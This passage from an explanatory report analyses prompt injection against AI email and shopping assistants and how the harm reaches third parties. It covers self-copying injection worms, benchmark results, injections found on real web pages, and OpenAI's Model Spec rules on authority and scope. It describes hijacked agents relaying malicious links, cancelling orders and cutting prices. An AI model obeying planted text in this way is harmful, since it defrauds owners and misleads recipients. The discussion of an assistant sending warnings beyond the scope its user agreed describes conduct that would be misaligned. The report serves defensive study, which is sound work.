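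*h* is the least certain of the three numbers, though one informal test suggests that it can be very low. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a few added lines of rules about what it must never do in response to an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. If these had been independent trials of a single attack, the true success rate would very probably be below 0.05%. Even at 0.05%, with *a* at 30%, each hijacked assistant would have to reach nearly 6,700 new people for the attack to grow.

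The 6,000 emails tried various attacks, however, and many were presumably poor. A worm needs only one text that works, and that text is likely to work on other assistants that run on the same model with similar instructions. So *h* could be close to zero for almost every injection but high for a rare exception. The participants were also trying to extract a secret that the assistant's rules specifically protected, which is a different task from getting an assistant to copy text into a reply.

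The share of people with assistants that read their mail is easier to predict, since it is probably rising. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (August 2026), Miessler expects attackers to wait until it is high enough. He thinks that by late 2026 or early 2027 most people will very likely have AI reading their email and texts, and that someone with a long list of addresses could then attack a great many assistants at once. His scenario assumes that someone has been preparing such a list. But the formula supports his basic reasoning, because doubling *a* doubles *R* even if the models become no easier to fool.

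### Whether it has happened outside a laboratory

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an injection spreading from one person's assistant to another's outside a laboratory. CBINEWS reports that OpenAI said in September it had no sign of these attacks in real security incidents or anywhere else outside its training environments.

Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to August 5, 2026 and found no public case of the full attack he describes. Besides self-copying, that attack requires a hidden instruction that lies dormant in many agents, a later trigger that activates it, and large-scale destruction of data. An email that only copied itself through a few dozen offices would not meet that definition, so his finding does not rule out such emails.

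Barracuda found that attackers already put instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails, but attackers have not visibly made those instructions copy themselves. A small outbreak could escape notice, since each recipient would see only an odd passage in a message from someone she knows. A large one would be harder to miss, because the copies would have to resemble each other for the attack to keep working, and mail providers already look for similar text across many messages.

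### Protecting the next recipient

A protection can stop an injection from spreading without being perfect. If *R* is 1.5, preventing slightly more than a third of the hijackings brings it below 1. Protecting one person's valuable secret is harder, because the first failure may expose it.

The most familiar protection is to have the user approve a message before it goes out. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* covers a security update to ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. In OpenAI's demonstration, a hijacked agent sent an unwanted message to a third party, and after the update it asked the user first. Approval should work better against self-copying text than against a false link, because the draft contains a passage the user never asked for. But replies often include the earlier message underneath, and few people reread it. Someone who must approve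 fifty replies a day will probably stop reading them closely.

Cross suggests a lighter rule that requires an agent to get approval for bulk messages and for overwriting shared files. That would spare users most of the interruptions, but the agent in OpenAI's email example sent a single reply, which the rule would have allowed. A better compromise might be to ask the user only when a draft repeats a long passage from something the assistant has read, and to show her that passage. The Virtual Donkey measures this overlap. A false alarm would then take her only a few seconds to deal with, which makes an error rate of 1.5% much more tolerable.

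Automated monitoring is a weaker substitute. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation if it identifies a problem. The agent does not wait for the review, so it could send an email before the review ends. OpenAI acknowledges that the service can miss problems and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

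Owners can also narrow an assistant's permissions. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company limits what any one worker can give away. Owners can similarly limit who an email assistant can write to and what it can read while writing.

An assistant that can reply only to the person who wrote to it will mostly send planted text back to its sender, which brings *n* close to zero. Morris II would also have had difficulty spreading through assistants that consulted only their earlier mail with the person they were writing to, because they would not have retrieved the attacker's email when writing to anyone else. Both limits make an email assistant significantly less useful, because people want it largely for passing information between people.

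Cross also recommends that agents exchange information in a fixed format that software checks before the next agent sees it. Two assistants booking a training session need little more than a date, a time and a yes or no, and a form with only those fields can't carry an instruction. This would work well for appointments and orders but not for most letters, which don't fit into a form.

Training reduces *h*. OpenAI has added self-copying to GPT-Red's goals, so its future models will be exposed to such injections before release, and OpenAI expects them to resist better. Every owner who uses those models benefits, including those who would never have set up protection themselves. This matters because blocking outgoing copies mainly protects strangers, so owners have little reason to pay for it or put up with the inconvenience.

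However, training one company's models does not protect recipients whose assistants use another company's. It is also unlikely to bring *h* to zero, since Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports OpenAI's view that these attacks may never be fully solved. CBINEWS speculates that the training could backfire by making models copy injections more stealthily. That is conceivable, but OpenAI's examples give no evidence of it.

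Owners who cannot retrain a model can still give it a warning. The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026) reports a study by Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL in which text passed from agent to agent through files of standing instructions. A one-paragraph warning cut the spread to near zero. Irarrázaval's assistant also had only a few lines of rules, which makes the result more believable, though neither case involved copies in outgoing email. Such instructions can backfire, as Lee, Jang and Choi found with a medical model, so owners should test a warning on the model that will receive it.

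A recipient has no control over these measures on the sender's side. Her most reliable option is to let her assistant read and summarise mail but not send it. She would still be exposed, because a planted instruction could distort the summary or add a false alert, as Permiso did with ChatGPT. But the text could reach her contacts only if she copied it into a message herself.

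## How the risk to third parties is measured

Developers and researchers usually report the danger of prompt injection as an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that hijack the assistant. This rate leaves out how many people then receive the attacker's link, code or advice. If a shop's assistant became half as easy to hijack but wrote to ten times as many customers, its attack success rate would fall even though attacks would reach more customers.

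### What a prompt-injection test records

A test needs a legitimate task, some content the assistant must read to do it, an instruction planted in that content, and an attacker's goal that software can check. For the shop's assistant, the task could be sending the day's delivery updates, and the attacker could use the note in the courier's email to get a different tracking link into them. After the run, a program checks what the assistant did and counts the attack as successful if the updates contain the attacker's link.

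AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024 and researchers still use, works this way. It simulates banking, travel, office work and the chat service Slack, with the planted text placed in something the assistant retrieves with a tool. It checks separately whether the assistant completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal, since both can happen in the same run.

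*DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of what an attacker might seek in such a test. Changing the recipient of a bank transfer mostly harms the owner, though the landlord or supplier who was due the money also goes without it. Disclosing private data harms whoever the data describes, which could be the owner or the owner's clients. If the goal were instead to make the assistant post a malicious link in Slack, the harm would fall mainly on the colleagues who read it. All three goals count equally towards the success rate. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed AgentDojo and several similar benchmarks and found none that recorded who bears the harm.

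Checking only for the attacker's exact goal can also miss attacks that partly succeed. Chen and colleagues therefore added a broader measure to AgentDojo, which also counts any run where the assistant changed something outside itself, such as by sending a message or editing a file. With no defences, an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Flash met the attacker's exact goal in 13.3% of attacked runs, while 53.9% met the broader measure. Many of those actions were presumably part of the legitimate task, so the gap between the two figures is not a count of harmful runs. But it includes any run where the attacker missed the goal and someone still received a garbled or unwanted message.

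A low rate can also mean that the assistant has stopped working. One combination of four defences reduced exact success to zero on AgentDojo's standard attacks, but the assistant then completed only 5% of its ordinary tasks. When Chen and colleagues wrote attacks to beat that combination, exact success rose to 8%.

### Results for current models

The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on who attacks it. OpenAI had human testers and GPT-Red, its automated attacker, propose injections against GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios. OpenAI reports that the humans succeeded in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. Human testing alone would therefore have missed most of the scenarios in which an attacker could hijack the model. The scenarios came from a copy of a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe, and they differed from the ones used to train GPT-Red.

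The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded, not the share of individual attempts. GPT-Red tries an attack, watches the response and tries again, so one scenario can include several attempts.

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and tries to override instructions that rank higher than the user's. This can still hurt third parties. De Ceukelaire, for example, got customer-service chatbots to email phishing messages to other people. After training against GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, it had one-sixth as many failures as the company's best model from four months earlier. Failure rates are higher when the attacker instead plants text in an email or web page.

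| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injections | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's indirect injections | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect injections | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injections | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agents in 129 scenarios | 0% |

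The GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and the Claude figures from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The GPT-6 figure is 100% minus the 97.13% robustness reported by Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The table is slightly out of date because in November 2026 OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic published a safety report on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are newer models.

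These numbers don't provide a sound basis for ranking the two companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 figures are averages over single attempts, while Gray Swan, a security company, gave its attackers 15 attempts. If each attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 44% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and the two tests used different attacks, so one figure can't be converted into the other. The zero in the 129 browser scenarios could also hide a small failure rate. If the scenarios were independent, a model that failed 2% of the time would still get through all of them about once in 14 tries.

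An older result shows that repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 99% by the hundredth. The gap suggests that attacks almost always failed in some situations and succeeded easily in others. An attacker who can email thousands of assistants needs to reach only one in a vulnerable situation.

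Some published attack success rates are for a model alone, and others are for a product with added safeguards. When Anthropic attacked its Chrome browser extension running on Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attempts succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% succeeded with the company's improved safeguards. A shop that builds its own assistant on the same model may not have those safeguards, and its customers cannot tell which rate applies.

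TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. They also don't distinguish between victims, although one of OpenAI's own tests shows how easily they could. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. A success rate would count all three attacks equally, even though the price changes cost the machine's owner money and the cancellation harmed a customer who had only placed an order.

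### Injected text that leaks into ordinary messages

Some tests also record harm to outsiders without counting it as a successful attack. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, describes a defence that changes a model's internal activity as it reads tool results, so that the model is less likely to treat planted text as an instruction. To evaluate it, he divides what can go wrong into three outcomes:

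- **Tool hijack:** the assistant uses a tool the attacker chose, with the attacker's content in it.
- **Parameter manipulation:** the assistant uses the right tool, but with something the attacker chose in a place the attacker was aiming at, such as a different link in a delivery update.
- **Contamination:** injected text leaks into some other legitimate action that the attacker was not aiming at.

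Russinovich counts tool hijack and parameter manipulation as compromise. Contamination is "reported but never counted as compromise".

This is reasonable for his purpose, which is to test whether the model obeys the attacker. An assistant that quotes a suspicious email to warn somebody about it also puts injected text into a message, and that should not count as a successful attack. But the recipient's risk depends on what the message contains, whether or not the assistant obeyed the attacker.

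Suppose the note in the courier's email contains an instruction for the shop's assistant to forward the customer list, and a link for "verifying" the request. The assistant doesn't forward the list, but it later copies the passage with the link into the day's summary for the shop's drivers. The attacker has failed to get the list and the shop has lost nothing, but a driver who trusts the summary may still click the link. If the driver also has an assistant, the copied text could hijack it too, as self-copying injections do.

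Parameter manipulation deserves more attention from anyone concerned with third parties, because it covers cases like the shop's false tracking link, where the assistant sends the right message to the right people with one wrong detail. It is also the outcome that CounterSteer handles worst. Across five models, the defence cut the rate of compromise on AgentDojo from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. It largely stopped tool hijacks but only reduced parameter manipulation.

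Russinovich traces the difference to when the model makes its decision. With a tool hijack, he could detect the decision while the model read the planted text, so a change at that stage can remove it. With parameter manipulation, he could detect the decision only when the model wrote the value. He therefore recommends controls that track where each value came from. The shop's software, for example, could refuse to send a tracking link unless it came from a source the shop had approved, which would work even if the attack had fooled the model.

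### A benchmark that separates the victims

At least one benchmark, StakeBench, now scores harm to third parties separately. Wang and colleagues built it around online shopping, with an AI agent acting for a user on a simulated marketplace. The user corresponds to the owner, and the sellers and the marketplace are third parties. Attackers could change only what an ordinary reviewer or seller can, such as reviews, ratings and product descriptions.

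Wang and colleagues wrote 22 attack templates and adapted them to 12 kinds of product, which made 264 cases. They ran each case three times on four assistants, made by pairing each of two web-browsing agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every run, they recorded whether the attack succeeded and whether it disrupted the user's own task. The table gives the results for planted text, averaged over the two models.

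| Direct victim | Agent | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | NanoBrowser | 49.5% | 18.5% |
| User | BrowserUse | 50.5% | 18.8% |
| Seller | NanoBrowser | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Seller | BrowserUse | 56.7% | 38.7% |

Attacks on sellers, which included biased reviews, malicious cancellations and inflated orders, succeeded more often than attacks on users. However, the two groups of attacks involved different requests, and some may have been harder for the agent to catch. The difference in success rates therefore doesn't prove that models protect sellers less carefully.

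The column on disruption matters because the user is the person most likely to raise the alarm, and she may investigate if the shopping goes wrong. Wang and colleagues call it "stealthy parasitism" when an attack succeeds and the user's task is still completed. Biased reviews, which harm sellers, and induced purchases tended to follow this pattern, so a seller could lose business because of an agent whose user was satisfied.

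The results for harm to the marketplace are harder to interpret. The researchers labelled every planted attack on a user or seller as also harming the marketplace in at least one way, since a fake notice, for example, undermines its authority. Marketplace harm therefore accompanies these attacks by definition, and its rate can't be compared directly with the others.

StakeBench also shows that attacks succeed more often when they resemble the user's request. Planted text that promoted the kind of product the user wanted succeeded in 71% of runs on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser, compared with 31% and 28% when it promoted another kind. Swapping one tracking link for another closely resembles the task the shop gave its assistant, so a test full of outlandish commands could underestimate the danger to the shop's customers.

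In another comparison, attacks succeeded in 97.2% of runs when BrowserUse started at the planted text, and in 70.8% when it had to complete the whole task from the home page. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to runs in which the agent got lost before it reached the text. A more competent agent would reach it more often, so some agents in older tests may have appeared safer only because they failed to get that far.

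The StakeBench study covers only shopping, tests no defences and uses models that are now old. Another language model judged the outcomes and agreed with human reviewers on about 91% of attack results. StakeBench also counts only one direct victim for each attack on a user or seller. For example, it counts an induced purchase as harm to the user, although Wang and colleagues recognise that rival sellers may lose more. For groups, it records whether anyone was harmed, but does not estimate how many people were or how much they lost.

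Other benchmarks classify harm by kind. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether the attacker's goal would cause financial loss, expose private information, distort a decision or do some other concrete damage. This is more useful than treating every successful attack alike, but it doesn't show who is harmed, since "financial harm" could mean a shop's lost takings or a customer's lost savings.

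### Injections on real web pages

All of these tests begin with text that a researcher has planted. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) examines how often people plant such text in practice. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed the subject.

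A search of Common Crawl found 12,075 confirmed prompt injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The true figures are probably higher, because the search would miss unfamiliar wording and most languages other than English. Common Crawl also contains little from behind logins, and a site can show an injection to AI agents but hide it from the archive's crawler.

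The researchers then added results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 injections. They had searched these services specifically for injections, so the added results help describe what people plant but not how common injections are. They sorted the full set by apparent aim, and some injections had more than one.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
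|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the AI's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets | 13 |

Most of these injections are part of a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their pages. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections, while comments and other contributions from ordinary users accounted for only 1.8%. Some injections, such as requests for random numbers, are meant to annoy data collectors rather than to steal from the public.

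The promotional injections are closest to the altered advice and malicious links in earlier sections. They include 1,040 that promote content or products, 502 that demand a positive review and 48 that recommend a job candidate, in which case the third parties would be the competing candidates. Separately, one host had 1,262 injections telling an AI to send its user to a different website. An AI that complied would be relaying a link, but the count does not show whether the website was harmful.

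Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They took 100 of them, asked 13 models to summarise the pages, and presented each page in four formats, for 5,200 runs. The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden on the page. In six cases a model identified the injection and obeyed it anyway. The experiment involved only summaries, so it doesn't show how often an agent with access to email would have passed something on.

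These rates are low partly because the attacks were crude. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and a determined attacker would write something better. Injections also tend to persist. Of the affected pages for which the researchers found a year-old archived copy, 65.8% already contained an injection then. An injection that fails at first can therefore work later, on a different assistant or after an owner switches to a weaker model.

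The problem may also have grown since the October 2025 snapshot. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither that figure nor their own count measures how many assistants opened the pages.

### From hijacks to people

To estimate harm to third parties, one has to multiply the attack success rate by the size of the audience and by the share of that audience who act:

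people affected = attempts × success rate × people reached per hijack × share who act

The figures in this example are invented.

| | Assistant that writes to many people | Assistant with one reader |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attack success rate | 2% | 2% |
| Hijacks | 20 | 20 |
| People each hijack reaches | 50 | 1 |
| Share who act on the message | 5% | 5% |
| People affected | 50 | 1 |

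A benchmark would give both assistants the same score. For the widely read assistant to affect only one person, the success rate of attacks on it would have to fall from 2% to 0.04%. Limiting each hijack to one recipient would have the same effect without changing the model. An owner's controls on outgoing messages can therefore matter more to third parties than the choice between two models whose scores differ by a percentage point.

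In the medical experiment, planted text succeeded in 94.4% of dialogues, but each dialogue had only one simulated patient. A hijacked assistant that answers the public on a busy website could do more damage at a much lower success rate because it reaches more people.

The calculation uses an average, which hides how unevenly the harm can be spread. If one of the 20 hijacked assistants writes to 981 people and the other 19 write to one person each, the average is still 50, but almost all the harm depends on a single assistant. The calculation also assumes that every hijack reaches different people and that the text spreads no further. If the text copies itself into more messages, the number of people reached is no longer fixed.

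Incident databases, unlike laboratory tests, provide evidence that an attack happened and some account of who was harmed. They are much worse at showing how common attacks are. An event appears in a database only if someone notices, understands and reports it, and a customer who clicks a false tracking link will probably report a scam without knowing that an AI was involved. Counting entries is also risky because the same incident can appear more than once. The Cline release has two entries in the OSV database and another in the AI Incident Database.

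Download counts and impressions help estimate how many people a hijacked assistant may have reached. The probable hijack of Cline's bot would count as one success in a benchmark, but the roughly 4,000 downloads of the unauthorised release give some indication of the scale of what followed. These counts don't show how many people were harmed, and they are available only because a registry or social network records them. Nobody publishes equivalent figures for the emails a shop's assistant sends.

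Several of the quantities in the formula appear to have no public measurements. Khodayari and colleagues counted planted pages, but nobody seems to have counted how often assistants read them, which is the actual number of attempts. Nobody appears to have recorded how many people a typical hijacked assistant reaches before somebody stops it, what share of them act on a message altered by planted text, or how much they lose. The number of people reached would be the easiest to obtain, since an owner who discovers a hijack can count the recipients in the assistant's outbox, but owners have little reason to publish it unless somebody requires them to.

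## What developers' rules say a model owes to non-principals

An owner can limit who an assistant writes to, but the company that trains the model decides how it should treat the people who receive its messages. Leading developers have begun to publish these decisions in documents called model specifications. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026) that there is little independent guidance on writing one, so each company has largely had to decide for itself what its models owe to third parties.

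OpenAI's Model Spec includes worked examples, some about planted instructions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added rules for agents in September 2025 and clarified them on October 27, 2025. The latest revision appears to be from October 29, 2026.

### Whose instructions count

OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority. A higher level beats a lower one, and within a level a later instruction beats an earlier one. For the small shop whose assistant sends delivery updates, the October 2025 levels would work roughly like this:

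| Level | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Model Spec rules that nobody can override | The assistant must not break the law |
| System | OpenAI | Special rules for younger users |
| Developer | The business that builds on the model | "Send each customer a daily update" |
| User | The person using the assistant | "Add a holiday greeting" |
| Guideline | Defaults that context can override | The usual tone of a message |
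| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, the assistant's own earlier messages | The courier's email |

The assistant's own messages are in the bottom row, so if a hijack gets planted text into one of its replies, that text does not become an instruction.

A principal can give authority to outside text by telling the model to follow it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on her company's internal wiki. The page is mostly genuine, but an attacker has added directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. The assistant should point these out and ask her before changing anything. According to the release notes, a model may also sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. Some exception like this is hard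 to avoid, because an assistant that never acted on what it read could not follow installation steps, but attackers can try to make their own instructions look like text that qualifies.

This order determines whom the assistant obeys, but not what it owes to people who cannot give it instructions. The shop's customers, for example, can lose money because of what the assistant sends them.

### Where outsiders come into the rules

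OpenAI's rules say that when an instruction is unclear, the assistant should consider the likely goals and preferences of everyone with a stake in the task, including third parties. If the shopkeeper asks the assistant to explain to customers why their parcels are late, it should presumably not send one customer's address to another, even though nobody mentioned privacy. The assistant considers the customers' interests to work out what the shopkeeper meant, not as a separate goal to pursue.

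OpenAI gives the example of a user who is having difficulties with a peer. The assistant can suggest ways to approach the peer, but it should "in no circumstances" message the peer on its own to resolve the matter.

OpenAI's rule on side effects gives outsiders some direct protection, because the assistant should prefer easily reversible methods that cause little disruption to users and "non-users". OpenAI lists sending emails among the side effects to control. But it defines a bad surprise as a lasting negative outcome that the user might not have intended. A malicious link in a delivery update fits that definition, since an honest shopkeeper would not want her customers robbed. The definition covers harm to a stranger less clearly when the user would not mind that harm.

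Some outsiders have firmer protection. In another example, a developer sets up a library assistant to provide any book in full, and a user asks for one. The assistant must refuse, because respect for creators' rights is a root rule and overrides the developer's instruction. This protects the book's author, who is neither the developer nor the user. But OpenAI uses root rules sparingly, mostly to prevent catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaches of the law. Most people who receive an assistant's messages therefore depend on the softer rules about interpretation and side effects.

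OpenAI also forbids the assistant to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", and gives whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. Instead, the company itself monitors for misuse automatically. After human review, it may refer cases to the police if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but not one it wants models to pursue on their own. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

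### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI has since reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected; neither description is limited to users.

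Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new Model Spec with the previous version and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. But OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user or developer can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he mentioned that Claude Opus found no practical difference, given what users could already do. The earlier version did let users agree which side effects were acceptable.

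That is fair when the side effects fall on the user's own files or money, since she can accept those risks for herself, but the people she writes to haven't accepted any risk. Under the new arrangement, she can sometimes waive a protection that exists for someone else, although OpenAI's firm safety rules still apply whatever she chooses.

OpenAI also changed its list of the main risks. It used to treat a model misled by a third party as a case of misaligned goals, but it now lists "third-party manipulation" as a separate category. The third party here is the attacker, so the new category gives hijacking more prominence without directly addressing its outside victims.

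Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's. The Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action, whereas *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, emphasises character and virtue. Outsiders can more easily check whether a model followed a rule, such as asking before it sends a message to a large group. Good character, if training really produces it, could protect outsiders in situations that no rule covers.

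### Three duties that are easy to confuse

An assistant could have a duty not to pass on harm, a duty to check something before passing it on, or a duty to warn people and correct the mistake afterwards. A developer can accept one of these duties without the others, because they require the model to act with very different amounts of independence.

Suppose a wedding photographer asks her AI assistant to send 40 of her contacts a link to a photo gallery. The assistant takes the details from a shared document, where an attacker has planted text telling AI assistants to use a different web address. It sends all 40 messages. An hour later, while working on something else, it discovers that the link leads to a fake login page. The photographer is at a wedding and isn't answering her phone.

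The duty not to pass on harm is the easiest to defend. If the assistant had discovered the problem after 20 messages, it could have stopped. Stopping needs no special permission, reveals nothing about the photographer and is easy to undo if the assistant turns out to be wrong. But this duty helps only when the assistant has some sign that the link is bad. Grok had no such sign when it accurately repeated the address in a promoted post.

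The duty to check with the user would have helped more in both cases. OpenAI tells the assistant to ask before any potentially harmful action when the source of an instruction is unclear. In its example, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for an email summarising it. The article ends with a request to search her mail for sensitive information and forward it to a stranger. The assistant should write the summary and ask whether she also wants the search and forwarding done. Asking matters because text pasted without quotation marks can look like the user's own instruction, with her authority behind it.

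KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a newer example from the October 2026 version of the Model Spec. An agent pays a user's bills automatically, but if the bank details have changed, it asks her first. The check protects both the user's money and the supplier waiting to be paid. The photographer's assistant could similarly ask whenever a gallery link points somewhere other than her usual website.

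OpenAI warns that repeated requests to confirm trivial actions could train users to approve everything. A check triggered only by a change, like the one on bank details, largely avoids this. It would miss a harmful page that an attacker put on the photographer's usual site, but doing that is much harder than editing a shared document.

Unlike the other two duties, the duty to warn or correct requires the assistant to take a new action. It must write to people again, in the photographer's name, about a subject she has not raised.

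### Whether the assistant may write to the 40 contacts

Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, the assistant may not send the warning unless the photographer has already allowed follow-up messages. She asked it to send a gallery link, and an assistant must keep to the scope agreed with its user, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's best interest. If a wider scope would give a much better result, the assistant should notify the user and ask for approval. It also may not have another agent send the warning, because the same scope applies to any agent it delegates to.

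The assistant should therefore tell the photographer immediately what it sent, to whom and when. It can draft a correction for her to approve, and it should stop using the link in any other messages.

The drawback is that if she doesn't look at her phone until the evening, some of her contacts may already have typed in their passwords. A human assistant would probably send the warning at once and explain later, and most employers would thank them for it. OpenAI compares the model to "a conscientious employee", so it is reasonable to ask why the model should do less.

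One reason is that this assistant has already acted on planted text once that day, and its new discovery is also based on something it read. The link might really be malicious, but an attacker could also send the assistant a false report that a genuine gallery link is dangerous, along with a "safe" replacement. If the assistant could warn people without permission, it would send the attacker's link to all 40 contacts, who would be more likely to hurry because the message was a warning.

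A better solution is for the photographer to give permission in advance. OpenAI's rules leave room for this, because the agreed scope can include acceptable side effects. She could allow one correction per mailing, sent only to the same people and copied to her, with a fixed text such as "Please don't open the link in my last message." The assistant could not add a link or any other text. An attacker who provoked a false alarm could still spoil a genuine mailing, but could not use the correction to spread anything.

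She could also make the original message easier to undo, in line with OpenAI's preference for reversible actions. Nobody can reliably recall an email, but if the link went through a page on her own website, she could disable it there or let the assistant do so. This would protect contacts who had not yet clicked, without sending another message. Those who had already entered a password would still need a warning.

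The rules protect her contacts least if she reads the assistant's report and decides not to warn them. She has to approve any warning, and she might refuse out of embarrassment or fear of losing clients. The assistant can push back politely, but it must respect her final decision, and the ban on whistleblowing prevents it from disclosing the problem without her approval. Her contacts' protection then depends on her conscience and any legal duty of care she owes them. Since honesty is one of OpenAI's five values, the assistant should at least not say the link is safe if a contact asks.

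### Whether rules can bind a hijacked model

Once a hijacked assistant has disregarded the Model Spec and is following an attacker's instructions, nothing in the Spec, including its rules about how to treat strangers, can stop it from sending the link.

OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour, and gives several reasons why they fall short of it. Training may lag behind new rules or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with them. It also can't cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then fail in a new situation. Attackers benefit most from the last two problems because they can keep searching for a situation that training missed.

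However, the rules can have an effect before any attack. OpenAI trains its models to follow them and, in March 2026, released test scenarios meant to cover as many of them as possible. A model that has learned to give outside text no authority should be harder to hijack, even if it sometimes obeys that text anyway.

A model can also break one rule and keep another. Claude 3 Haiku's refusals to recommend thalidomide in the JAMA Network Open experiment suggest that concern about harm can protect someone even when planted text appears to have a user's authority. The results for newer models showed that this protection is unreliable, and it is probably weaker still against a false link, which doesn't look dangerous the way thalidomide does.

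Some duties also apply after the hijack ends. The photographer's assistant is working normally when it discovers the bad link, so it can follow the rule that it should tell her.

OpenAI says that publishing its rules also helps the public tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". A customer who receives a malicious link can point to a standard that the model failed to meet, although this doesn't recover any money she lost. OpenAI also stresses that the rules describe only the model, while the product also includes monitoring and other safeguards. These safeguards matter most while a model is hijacked, because they don't depend on the model following its rules.

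### The case against wide duties

An assistant that tried to protect everybody affected by its messages would be little use. A complaint to a landlord, a low offer for a used car and a successful job application can all leave somebody else worse off. OpenAI tells its models never to refuse a request unless the chain of command requires it. In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should help without adding a moral judgment. A broad duty to prevent harm to third parties would give the model a reason to refuse that request, or to write a deliberately weak complaint to the landlord.

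This argument works well against a duty to prevent all harm, but it is much weaker against a duty not to relay an attacker's content. The tenant means to send the complaint, whereas the photographer never meant to send a fake login page, so the assistant serves both her and her contacts by stopping it. In most hijacks, the owner and the recipients both want the attacker's messages stopped.

Their interests are more likely to diverge when the assistant sends warnings. A message to the photographer's contacts would reveal that she uses an AI assistant and that somebody tricked it. If a lawyer's assistant wrote to everyone it had emailed, it might reveal who her clients were. KIberblick takes another example from the 2026 version, in which a user has told the model that she is pregnant and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. A model that decided for itself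 what other people ought to know could easily make that kind of mistake.

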